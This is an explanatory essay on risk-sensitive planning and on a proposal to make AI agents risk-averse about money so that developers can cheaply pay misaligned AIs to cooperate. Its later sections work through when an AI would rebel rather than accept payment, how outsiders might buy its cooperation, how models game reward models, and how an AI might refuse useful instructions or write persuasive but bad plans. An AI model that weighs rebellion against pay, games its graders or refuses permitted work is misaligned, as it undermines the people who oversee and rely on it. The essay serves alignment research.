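Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced exponential utility to sequential decision problems in 1972. The agent maximises (1/β) log E[exp(β*R*)], where *R* is the return and a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. This objective is the certainty equivalent under the exponential utility of the earlier sections, with β = −*a*.

Other measures change the weight given to each return but not the return itself. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of runs. If α is 0.75, the worst three quarters of G's runs consist of all the failures and half of the successes, so G's CVaR is (0.25 × 100)/0.75 = 33.3 lives.

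CVaR belongs to a family called distorted means. Let *q*(τ) be the return a fraction τ of the way from the worst run to the best, and let *w*(τ) be the total weight given to the worst share τ of runs. A distorted mean is ∫ *w*′(τ)*q*(τ) dτ, which is the ordinary average when *w*(τ) = τ. CVaR uses *w*(τ) = min(τ/α, 1), and squaring probabilities, as in the examples of Buchak's rule, corresponds to *w*(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)².

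| Measure | Setting | Value of G | The agent takes S if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility | β = −0.01 | 38.0 | β is below about −0.0082 |
| CVaR | α = 0.75 | 33.3 | α is below 5/6 |
| Distorted mean | Squared probabilities | 25.0 | *w*(½) is above 0.6 |

People who work with risk often prefer CVaR because α is easy to interpret. The main complaint about exponential utility in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) is that β is hard to choose and depends on the unit of reward. For example, if the designer counts lives in tens and leaves β at −0.01, G is worth 4.9 tens and S is worth 4, so the agent switches to G.

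A cruder fault of CVaR is that outcomes above its cut-off do not affect it. If α is 0.5 or less, CVaR values G at zero, so an agent that can only attempt G or stay in harbour has no reason to attempt G.

### A plan abandoned halfway

CVaR can also lead an agent to make a plan and then drop it. Suppose a rescue on Monday, which the agent cannot influence, saves either 100 people or nobody, with equal probability. On Tuesday the agent learns the result and chooses S or G for another 100 people. It wants to maximise the CVaR of the total number saved over the two days, with α = 0.5.

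On Sunday, the agent compares its options for Tuesday. With S, the total will be 40 or 140, and the worst half of runs averages 40. With G, the total will be 0, 100 or 200, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and the worst half averages 50. So the agent plans to choose G.

On Tuesday, the agent applies the same measure to the outcomes that are still possible. If Monday's rescue failed, S guarantees a total of 40, while the worst half of G's runs averages 0. If it succeeded, S guarantees 140, while the worst half of G's runs averages 100. The agent therefore chooses S in both cases, which lowers its score by Sunday's standard from 50 to 40.

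The agent changes its mind because "the worst half" refers to different runs on the two days. On Sunday, the worst half can be the runs in which Monday's rescue fails. The agent averages over those runs, and G has the higher average. By Tuesday, after a failure, the agent is already in that half, and it averages over only the worst half of the runs that are still possible.

This is called time inconsistency. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes its general form, in which a person judges one prospect riskier than another in every possible state tomorrow, but less risky today. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that it can arise whenever someone reapplies the same risk measure to the remaining total in each period.

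### Planning backwards

Planners usually work backwards to avoid searching through every possible plan. They find the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This method, called dynamic programming, only works if the best last action doesn't depend on the reward the agent has already collected or on what might have happened in other runs.

Exponential utility meets both conditions. The value of an action is the certainty equivalent of its immediate reward plus the certainty equivalent of the best that can follow:

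*Q*(*x*, *a*) = *U*(*r*) + (1/β) log Σ *p*(*x*′) exp(β max *Q*(*x*′, *a*′)).

Here *U*(*r*) is the certainty equivalent of the reward for taking action *a* in state *x*, and *p*(*x*′) is the probability of moving to state *x*′. With β = −0.01, the agent values Tuesday's S at 40 and G at 38, whatever happened on Monday. Monday's rescue adds 38 to either plan. The agent therefore prefers S on Sunday, by 78 to 76, and still prefers it on Tuesday.

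In 2023, Marthe and colleagues showed how unusual this is. For runs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, they asked which measures a planner can maximise exactly by working backwards, even if it keeps track of the full distribution of returns. Any such measure must not reverse its ranking of two gambles when both are mixed with the same third gamble, or when the same fixed amount is added to both. CVaR and squared probabilities fail the first condition, and the square root of the total fails the second.

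The only continuous measures with both properties are the average, exponential utility, and measures that rank gambles in the same way as one of these. The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to reduce the measure to an expected utility. The condition about fixed amounts then leaves only linear and exponential functions, as it did for the planner when other people were already safe.

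The continuity condition matters because an agent that cares only about the worst possible return can also plan backwards. Its measure is not continuous, because a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster changes it completely. This worst-case measure is the limit of exponential utility as β goes to negative infinity.

Many algorithms learn the distribution of returns and then use CVaR or a distorted mean to choose each action. The theorem implies that these algorithms can't guarantee the best policy by the measure they use, although Marthe and colleagues note that they sometimes learn faster and get a higher average return. Measuring the CVaR of a fixed policy is much easier. The planner can approximate the distribution with a limited number of representative returns, and the error grows at most with the square of the number of steps. Test results on a chain of 70 steps were consistent with this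 bound.

### Remembering the total

One way to keep the agent to its plan is to let it remember what it has collected. This works for CVaR because of an identity that replaces the worst share of runs with a target η:

CVaR = max over η of {η − E[max(η − *R*, 0)]/α}.

For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall. In the example, the best target is 100. After a failure on Monday, S would leave the agent 60 short, while G would leave it either 100 short or on target, an average shortfall of 50. It therefore chooses G, as planned. Averaged over success and failure on Monday, its shortfall is 25, so its score is 100 − 25/0.5 = 50, as it expected on Sunday.

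The stock used by Ávila Pires and colleagues, described in the previous section, does this job when the designer discounts rewards. They prove that planning with a stock can maximise any expected utility of the return if the number of steps is limited and there is no discounting. With discounting, multiplying every return by the discount factor γ must not change the ranking of gambles. Planning with a stock therefore works for the shortfall from a target but not for exponential utility, the reverse of the situation without a stock. They trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong and found that changing its starting stock was enough to make it aim for different final scores.

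Tracking the running total requires a lot of computation, because the total can have a great many values and the planner needs a best action for each. Some researchers have tried to reduce this by tracking an adjusted risk level instead. In the example, α would rise from 0.5 to 1 after a failure on Monday, so the agent would use a plain average on Tuesday. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that popular methods of this kind can miss the best policy for CVaR, however finely they divide the risk levels. These methods assume that the planner can find the worst case and choose the best action in either order, which is not always true.

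The 2025 paper by Marthe, Bounan and colleagues returns to exponential utility. It computes the best policy for every value of β, which is feasible because only a finite number of policies are ever best, each over whole intervals of β. The planner then picks the policy that does best on an approximation to CVaR. The approximation is never higher than the true CVaR but can be far below it. For G with α = 0.75, it gives about 14 lives instead of 33. It is more accurate when the return can take many values, which is also when tracking the total takes the most computation.

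### Applying the measure afresh at each step

The agent can instead apply CVaR separately at each step, to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. In the example, the agent plans on Sunday to choose S because it calculates that it will prefer S on Tuesday, so it never abandons the plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) relies on a theorem that every time-consistent risk measure has this step-by-step form under some basic conditions.

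When an agent applies risk aversion separately at each step, its caution builds up over the steps. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) illustrates this with two steps that each cost either 2 or 0, with equal probability. The total cost averages 3 over the worst half of runs. An agent that considers only the worst half of outcomes at each step instead assumes a cost of 2 both times, for a total of 4.

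In the rescues, an agent that applies CVaR at each step with α = 0.5 values each attempt at G at zero, so it also values 100 independent attempts at zero. Yet even in the worst half of such series, G saves about 4,600 people on average, more than the 4,000 that S saves. The agent gives up this advantage, just as the sophisticated planner did when she chose S in every rescue.

The agent's choices also depend on when it learns the results. If it learns the results of two attempts at G together, it values them at 50 lives, but if it learns them one at a time, it values them at 0. The chances of saving each number of people are the same in both cases. A designer who cares about the final total should therefore have the agent remember the total so far, even though this takes more computation.

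### Uncertainty about the world and the reward

An agent may be unsure of the probabilities themselves. The new rescue boat, for example, works either 25% or 75% of the time, so attempting G saves 25 people on average in one case and 75 in the other. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that average over chance events but apply a risk measure to their uncertainty about the probabilities. It finds that, among measures that depend only on the probabilities of the results and never penalise better results, backward planning works in general only for the worst case, the best case and the average. An agent that plans this way must therefore value G at 25, 75 or 50. Exponential utility, which works for chance events, does not work in general for uncertainty about the probabilities.

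An agent may also be unsure whether its reward is right, and it can be careful about this while remaining risk-neutral about lives. Suppose a program scores rescue plans by estimating how many people each would save. Its scores for familiar plans are accurate, and the best familiar plan saves 40. Unfamiliar plans save 20 people on average, with a standard deviation of 10, but their scores contain errors with a standard deviation of 30. If the number saved and the errors are both normally distributed, an unfamiliar plan that scores 100 will save only 28 people on average, because most of the high score is error. A risk-neutral agent that corrects for this overestimate will look cautious, because it picks the familiar plan.

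*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned a similar idea into a method. In its example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and never thinks about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. The robot treats her reward function as evidence of what she wants, and assigns probabilities to the true rewards that would have made her function a good choice in the test environment. A reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so the robot can't infer from her function which one she meant. When it meets lava, it therefore plans cautiously and goes around, while a robot that takes the function literally drives through.

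The detour comes from the robot's cautious planning, not from uncertainty alone. A risk-neutral robot that thought lava was as likely to be good as bad would average the possibilities to zero and take the shortcut. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes cautious planning that can maximise the worst-case reward of each state or of each whole path. A risk-neutral designer can still defend cautious planning if things she failed to foresee are more often harmful than helpful, which seems plausible for a robot that meets lava.

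Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes on too long, the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model, and the answers get worse while their scores keep rising.

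*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested a remedy for overoptimisation that uses several reward models and either counts only the lowest score or subtracts a penalty when the scores disagree. A much larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. When the language model only generated many answers and kept the one with the best score, the remedy practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. With full reinforcement learning, it always reduced overoptimisation.

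Later work was less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) also found that groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the members differed from the start of their training and not just in its final stage. But some kinds of exploitation remained because every member made similar errors. If all the reward models overrate a certain style of answer, even the lowest score is too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) takes this limit as given and examines only when averaging several evaluators can help.

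### Language models trained on their worst answers

Even if the reward model is accurate, a language model can give good answers on average but occasionally give a very harmful one. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore replaces the average reward with CVaR. During training, the method ranks the model's answers by reward and updates the model using the lowest-ranked ones.

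According to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most such training still maximises the average reward. The method it proposes gives extra weight to rare, excellent answers, which is the opposite of risk aversion. That is sensible when a user can generate many answers and keep the best. A planner who could attempt G twice and keep the better result would save 75 people on average, so she would have no reason to choose S.

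A model trained with CVaR has a fixed level of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose caution the user can adjust by setting α. They trained it at five levels of α between 0.1 and 0.9 and tested it at four levels in between. The adjustable parts added about 1% to the model's size. The table shows some results for Pythia-70M, a small model, on avoiding harmful answers and writing positive film reviews. Each figure is the average score over the worst 20% or 80% of answers, and higher is better.

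| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Original model, with α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained separately for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
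| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model comes very close to models trained separately for each level. Telling the original model in the prompt how cautious to be has much less effect. A different language model, judging the answers for safety, chose the separately trained model's answers over the adjustable model's 56% of the time at the strictest test level and about 53% of the time at the others.

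The case for an adjustable model is weaker on harmlessness. The model trained on the worst 10% of answers does almost as well at both levels, and the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, about 0.2. In film reviews, the same model scores 0.79 instead of 0.90 over the worst 80%, so extra caution may lower the score there, but these scores also vary by more than 0.2 between runs.

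With perfect training, α would make no difference. The reward in this objective includes a penalty that grows as the model makes an answer more likely than it was originally. A perfectly trained risk-neutral model would make good answers more likely until the penalty cancelled their advantage and every answer had the same net reward. Its worst 10% of answers would then be as good as its average. No other model could have a better worst 10%, because that would require a higher average, and risk-neutral training already maximizes the average. The effects of α in the table must therefore come from limits on the model and its training, and they may not carry over to much larger models. Liu and colleagues also report that, in experiments with models of 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable model again performs comparably to separately trained ones.

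They acknowledge that their scores come mostly from automated reward models, which the language model may learn to exploit, and that they don't know how a designer should choose α. A user could also raise α to make the model less careful, so they recommend limiting α to a tested range in medicine, law and emergency response.

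## The proposal to make AI agents risk-averse in resources

A return is a score that designers use in training, so an agent that is cautious about its return may still gamble with money or power. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to make AI systems cautious about resources instead, which are things an agent can use for almost any goal, such as money and computing power. Their report *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought in June 2026, gives an example that matches S and G in dollars, where the AI should prefer $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

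The aim is to let developers cheaply pay a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals they did not intend, to cooperate. Developers would pay AIs for their work and, after some checks, let them spend the money as they like. An AI that wants to make paperclips could use its pay to make some, and it would lose this income if it rebelled and failed.

### What cooperation costs

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks that a rebellion has an even chance of winning it all the resources in the universe and will otherwise leave it with nothing. If the AI is risk-neutral in resources and certain that humans will honor their offer, it cooperates only if they offer more than half of those resources. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will honor the offer, they have to offer more than 98%.

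Now suppose the AI has the utility function 1 − exp(−*aw*), where *w* is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and *a* is 0.01. Rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5, because owning everything has a utility of almost exactly 1. If the AI thinks a promise of *x* dollars has a 51% chance of being kept, the promise has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01*x*)). This is more than 0.5 when exp(−0.01*x*) is below 1/51, so *x* must be above 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Thornley and MacAskill give a figure of about $394.

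In general, if the AI expects to be paid with probability *p* and expects a rebellion to succeed with probability *q*, the promised payment must exceed (1/*a*) × ln(*p*/(*p* − *q*)). No promise is large enough if *q* is at least *p*. The table shows how this minimum changes.

| Risk aversion *a*, per dollar | Payment 51%, rebellion 50% | Payment 90%, rebellion 50% | Payment 90%, rebellion 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
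| 0.1 | $39 | $8 | $45 |
| 0.01 | $393 | $81 | $450 |
| 0.0001 | $39,318 | $8,109 | $44,998 |
| 0.000001 | $3.93 million | $0.81 million | $4.50 million |

These are total values, which developers can pay as a daily wage. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $393 is equivalent to about 11 cents a day, and $3.93 million to about $1,080 a day. If many copies of an AI run at once and each cares only about its own pay, developers must pay every copy. A million copies would cost about $108,000 a day at the lower wage and over a billion dollars a day at the higher one. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each copy, and paying far more than the minimum when the minimum is small, both in case developers misjudge the AI and because AIs may have moral claims of their own.

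A very cautious AI would be even cheaper to pay, but it would be tempted by small thefts that are likely to succeed. Suppose an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if *a* = 0.01, but steals if *a* is above about 0.072. At the other extreme, an AI with *a* = 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums. It prefers a guaranteed 40% of a prize to a 50% chance of the whole prize only when the prize is above about $820,000.

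### From money to final values

Suppose an agent values paperclips linearly, and every dollar buys it one more paperclip, however many it has already bought. If it knows this and always chooses what it believes serves its values best, it must be risk-neutral about dollars. It prefers an even chance of $100, which buys 50 paperclips on average, to a guaranteed $40, which buys 40. The same is true of an agent that values lives linearly and can save one more life for every thousand dollars.

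Training that makes such an agent risk-averse about dollars must therefore change its values, its beliefs about what money buys, or its ability to act on them. Thornley and MacAskill think that an agent with badly mistaken beliefs or poor reasoning would do worse in the rest of its training, so they conjecture that this training changes its final values. The agent might still want only paperclips but value *n* of them at 1 − exp(−0.01*n*), or it might come to want something else, such as following instructions. Developers can pay it to cooperate in either case.

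The argument assumes that the last dollar buys as much as the first. A planner who values lives linearly but funds the cheapest rescues first is risk-averse about money, although she still chooses G over S. But diminishing returns can't produce the caution the proposal needs. An agent that values paperclips linearly would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of all the universe's resources only if $394 could buy at least 98% as many paperclips as those resources could provide.

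It is less certain that training would change the agent's values in the right way, because developers can afford to train it only on small prizes. Suppose its utility follows the exponential curve up to $1,000 and then continues in a straight line at the same slope. This agent makes every training choice correctly, but it prefers an even chance of $3 million to a sure $1,000, and it would rebel for a chance of something much larger. Thornley and MacAskill hope that a simple function is more likely to carry over to large stakes than one that changes form partway. They suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), they describe first results with a small language model as substantial but imperfect.

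Under the proposal, AI agents would be risk-averse in real resources rather than in points that developers control, although points would be cheaper. An AI could learn to be cautious about points and still value paperclips linearly, just as the planner in the first section applied a curve to lives but not to wetlands. Treating money and paperclips differently is harder, since money buys paperclips. But an AI could still learn to be cautious about lotteries without this ever affecting how it thinks about larger opportunities.

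### Why exponential utility

The planner who takes the square root of the total and the planner who squares probabilities both prefer S to G, but an AI with either kind of caution would still require a large payment not to rebel. If it trusts the promise of payment at 51% and gives rebellion a 50% chance of success, it would need to be promised more than 96% of everything, compared with 98% for a risk-neutral AI. The payment must be this large because both rules let the value of a prize grow without limit as the prize gets larger.

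Some other curves have an upper limit but make the price depend on what the AI already owns. One is u(*w*) = −1/*w*, which, like the square root, has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that the agent's caution stays the same when its wealth and the stakes grow in proportion. If an AI with this curve would keep its savings after a failed rebellion, then with the same two probabilities the promise must be worth more than 50 times those savings. That is $500 for an AI with $10 and $50 million for an AI with $1 million. With exponential utility the price stays at $393, so the AI does not become more willing to rebel as it gets richer.

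This property also makes the AI's choices easier to grade in training. With exponential utility, a trainer can work out which gamble the AI should choose without knowing how much it thinks it owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts the earnings of copies of itself as its own.

Thornley and MacAskill also think that a capable AI would have little reason to abandon this kind of caution. Unlike probability weighting, exponential utility satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which protect an agent from any series of trades that is sure to lose it money. An exponential agent also isn't swayed by long-run arguments, so having many copies or many choices ahead wouldn't lead the AI back to risk neutrality. This looked like a fault in a planner trying to save lives, but it is useful in an AI that is meant to stay cautious. Thornley and MacAskill admit that these preferences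 seem unwise, but they propose them as a safeguard, and an agent can be safe to employ even if it is a poor guide to what matters.

The argument is weaker if the AI cares about the total number of paperclips in the world, because human activity makes that total uncertain and a successful rebellion would remove the uncertainty. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that, even if a successful rebellion yields only 1,000 paperclips, removing the uncertainty raises the payment needed for the AI to cooperate by 23 cents, however uncertain the total is. But their proof assumes that the AI's expected utility is finite. If the background is as uncertain as the one that left the exponential planner unable to rank S and G, the AI's expected utility is minus infinity whether it cooperates or rebels, so no payment can make it prefer to cooperate.

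### Acting for a user

An AI that is cautious about its own money need not be cautious about a user's, but a commission can make it so. Suppose a user wants the highest average profit and can either make $40,000 for sure or take an even chance of $100,000. If the AI has *a* = 0.01 and earns a 0.1% commission, it is choosing between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100, so it takes the sure profit.

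The user can correct this by paying proportionally more for larger profits. If the AI earns −ln(1 − 0.000005 × profit)/0.01 dollars, it gets $22.31 for the smaller profit and $69.31 for the larger. These payments have utilities of 0.2 and 0.5, in the same ratio as the profits. The gamble now has an expected utility of 0.25, so the AI takes it. The payment becomes infinite at a profit of $200,000, so the user must make the 0.000005 small enough for the largest profit she expects. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to hedge funds, which use bonuses to make cautious traders take more risk with the fund's money.

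The proposal includes a similar formula for paying AIs during ordinary training. Suppose an AI with *a* = 0.01 earns a reward of 1 at each of three steps, and its developers want each reward to add 0.1 to its utility. They would pay it $10.54, then $11.78, then $13.35. Because each unit of reward adds the same utility, training that maximises the AI's expected reward also maximises the expected exponential utility of its pay. This training teaches caution only if the total reward can take more than two values. If a task can only succeed or fail, cautious and risk-neutral agents both maximise the chance of success.

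A richer AI might also work less hard, since each extra dollar adds less to its utility. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the utility curve describes choices between gambles and implies nothing about effort. That is true if the AI cares only about its wealth, or if it treats effort as equivalent to losing a fixed amount of wealth. But if it also values something separately from wealth, such as finishing quickly, extra pay will matter less by comparison as it gets richer. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to work equally hard at every level of wealth.

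### Caution about disasters

Exponential utility makes losses matter far more than gains. An agent that applies it to lives with *a* = 0.01 turns down a near-certain chance of saving any number of people if there is also a one-in-100-million chance of causing 2,000 deaths. Saving people can add at most 1 to its utility, while the deaths would subtract about 485 million.

If training made an AI risk-averse about money, and the AI cared only about human welfare and could turn money into welfare linearly, it would also be risk-averse about welfare. It might refuse a useful instruction, or even try to end humanity to avoid a tiny chance of a worse future, as in Pettigrew's argument. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining risk aversion about money with the goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with AIs that follow instructions within limits, because the worst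 outcome for such an AI is a serious act of disobedience.

Paying the AI reduces the problem, because a modest sum removes most of the harm that a disaster does by the AI's standards. Suppose the AI values a good that always costs a dollar per unit, and has an independent 20% chance of losing 2,000 units unless a rebellion succeeds. Rebelling with an even chance of success leaves a 10% chance of disaster. Cooperating leaves a 20% chance, but in 51% of those cases the AI also has $394, which reduces the harm by a factor of about 51. Cooperation is then as bad as a 9.998% chance of the full disaster, so the AI narrowly prefers it.

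Similar arithmetic determines which risky instructions the AI will follow. If it is 90% confident that it could receive and spend its pay even if a disaster happened, it accepts an instruction that makes the disaster up to about ten times as likely. To accept one that makes the disaster 1,000 times as likely, it must be 99.9% confident. Sensible requests can increase a risk that much if the original risk is tiny, so the AI may still refuse some of them.

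### Objections to the deal

The proposal stops working once the AI thinks that rebellion is more likely to succeed than payment is to arrive. An AI that is certain of being paid $800 rebels only if its chance of success is above 99.97%, but if it is only 95% sure of the pay, a 95% chance is enough. Its savings don't restrain it unless it would lose them in a failed rebellion, because under exponential utility, wealth that is safe either way doesn't affect its choices. Past payments help mainly by building trust, which is hard because developers control most of what an AI sees and people often make it false offers. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers always pay what they promise, keep a channel in which nobody makes false offers, and set up legal trusts to honour deals.

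They accept that these steps won't restrain an extremely powerful AI, but they hope developers can use the work of weaker, cooperative AIs to align the more powerful ones that follow. Critics reply that the proposal may only postpone a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed. The delay is therefore worth little unless the work that developers buy in the meantime solves the alignment problem.

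A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the deals would remove early warnings, because AIs that expected to fail would no longer rebel. The reply was that an AI could reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion. Some critics doubt that evidence from a deal would alarm the public as much as a failed rebellion. They may be right, but a rebellion by a risk-neutral AI might succeed. Thornley suggests a test that many people could repeat, in which they give an AI some money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it does.

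Paying AIs to admit misalignment might seem to reward them for being misaligned, or for pretending to be. A reader of Forethought's forum post pointed out that employers don't pay workers to report themselves for this reason. The reply was that the AI would be paid first, whatever its goals were, and developers would learn about its goals from how it spent the money.

When research plans are hard to judge, people may pay for whichever one they find convincing, which gives an AI a reason to write a convincing plan even if it isn't a good one. Thornley and MacAskill propose that developers promise to pay later, once they can judge the work. If good work would end any chance of a successful rebellion, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the promise will be kept, it needs a payment of $393 in present value, or about $633 in five years' time, to choose good work. It must also think that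 it is more likely to get paid for good work than either to get paid for bad work or to rebel successfully. In answer to critics, Thornley separates a wage, which the AI receives as long as it does as asked and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious, from a later bonus for good work. The bonus gives the AI a reason to want its employers to survive and learn to judge well. If they never learn, the AI again has a reason to write plans that are convincing but may not be good.

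If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, other people or other AIs may be able to buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill answer that an outsider can't make up for low credibility by offering more. An AI that thinks its developers are 51% likely to keep a promise of $394 will turn down a 50% chance of the universe from anyone else. But if it thinks an outsider is 60% likely to pay, an offer of about $180 is enough to win it over. Developers should usually be more credible, since they have a public record of paying and an AI may suspect that a stranger's offer is a test. The safeguard fails if they lose that advantage, for example by breaking promises.

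### Satisfying cheap preferences

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) starts from preferences that an AI may already have. For example, training might leave an AI wanting a high score from whoever grades its work. Developers could easily give it that score as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. The AI would then have little to gain from rebelling and something to lose. As in Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, this works only while the AI thinks that developers are more likely to keep the deal than a rebellion is to succeed.

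The two proposals differ when an AI has more than one goal. Suppose that 90% of an AI's utility comes from a high score and 10% from its share of the universe's resources, which it values linearly. If developers give it only 30% of the score it wants, cooperation is worth 0.27 and a rebellion with an even chance of success is worth 0.5, so it rebels. If they give it the full score, cooperation is worth 0.9, and it rebels only if its chance of success is above 90%. But its desire for resources then decides every choice that doesn't put the score at risk. Redwood Research warns that satisfying the preferences that take few resources to satisfy could make such an AI act much like one that wants only power. Thornley and MacAskill's training is meant to prevent this by making each additional resource worth less to the AI, whatever it would spend the resources on.

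Developers also need to find out what an AI wants. Redwood Research proposes offering it a choice between a sure reward and a gamble on something better, to see how large the sure reward must be before the AI prefers it. In a trial, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 could choose between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It chose the donation the first time and declined to choose the second time, saying both times that it had no hidden preferences. Two attempts can't show whether this was true.

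Satisfying an AI's wish for a high score may also help with work that is hard to judge. An AI that will get the score anyway has no reason to write a plan that merely looks good, so if it also wants to help, its wish to help can guide its work. But it might become lazy. A bonus for good results would restore its effort, but would also give it a reason to please the grader again. If the AI has no wish to help, guaranteeing it a high score does not make it do good research, and developers would have to pay it for the research as Thornley and MacAskill propose.
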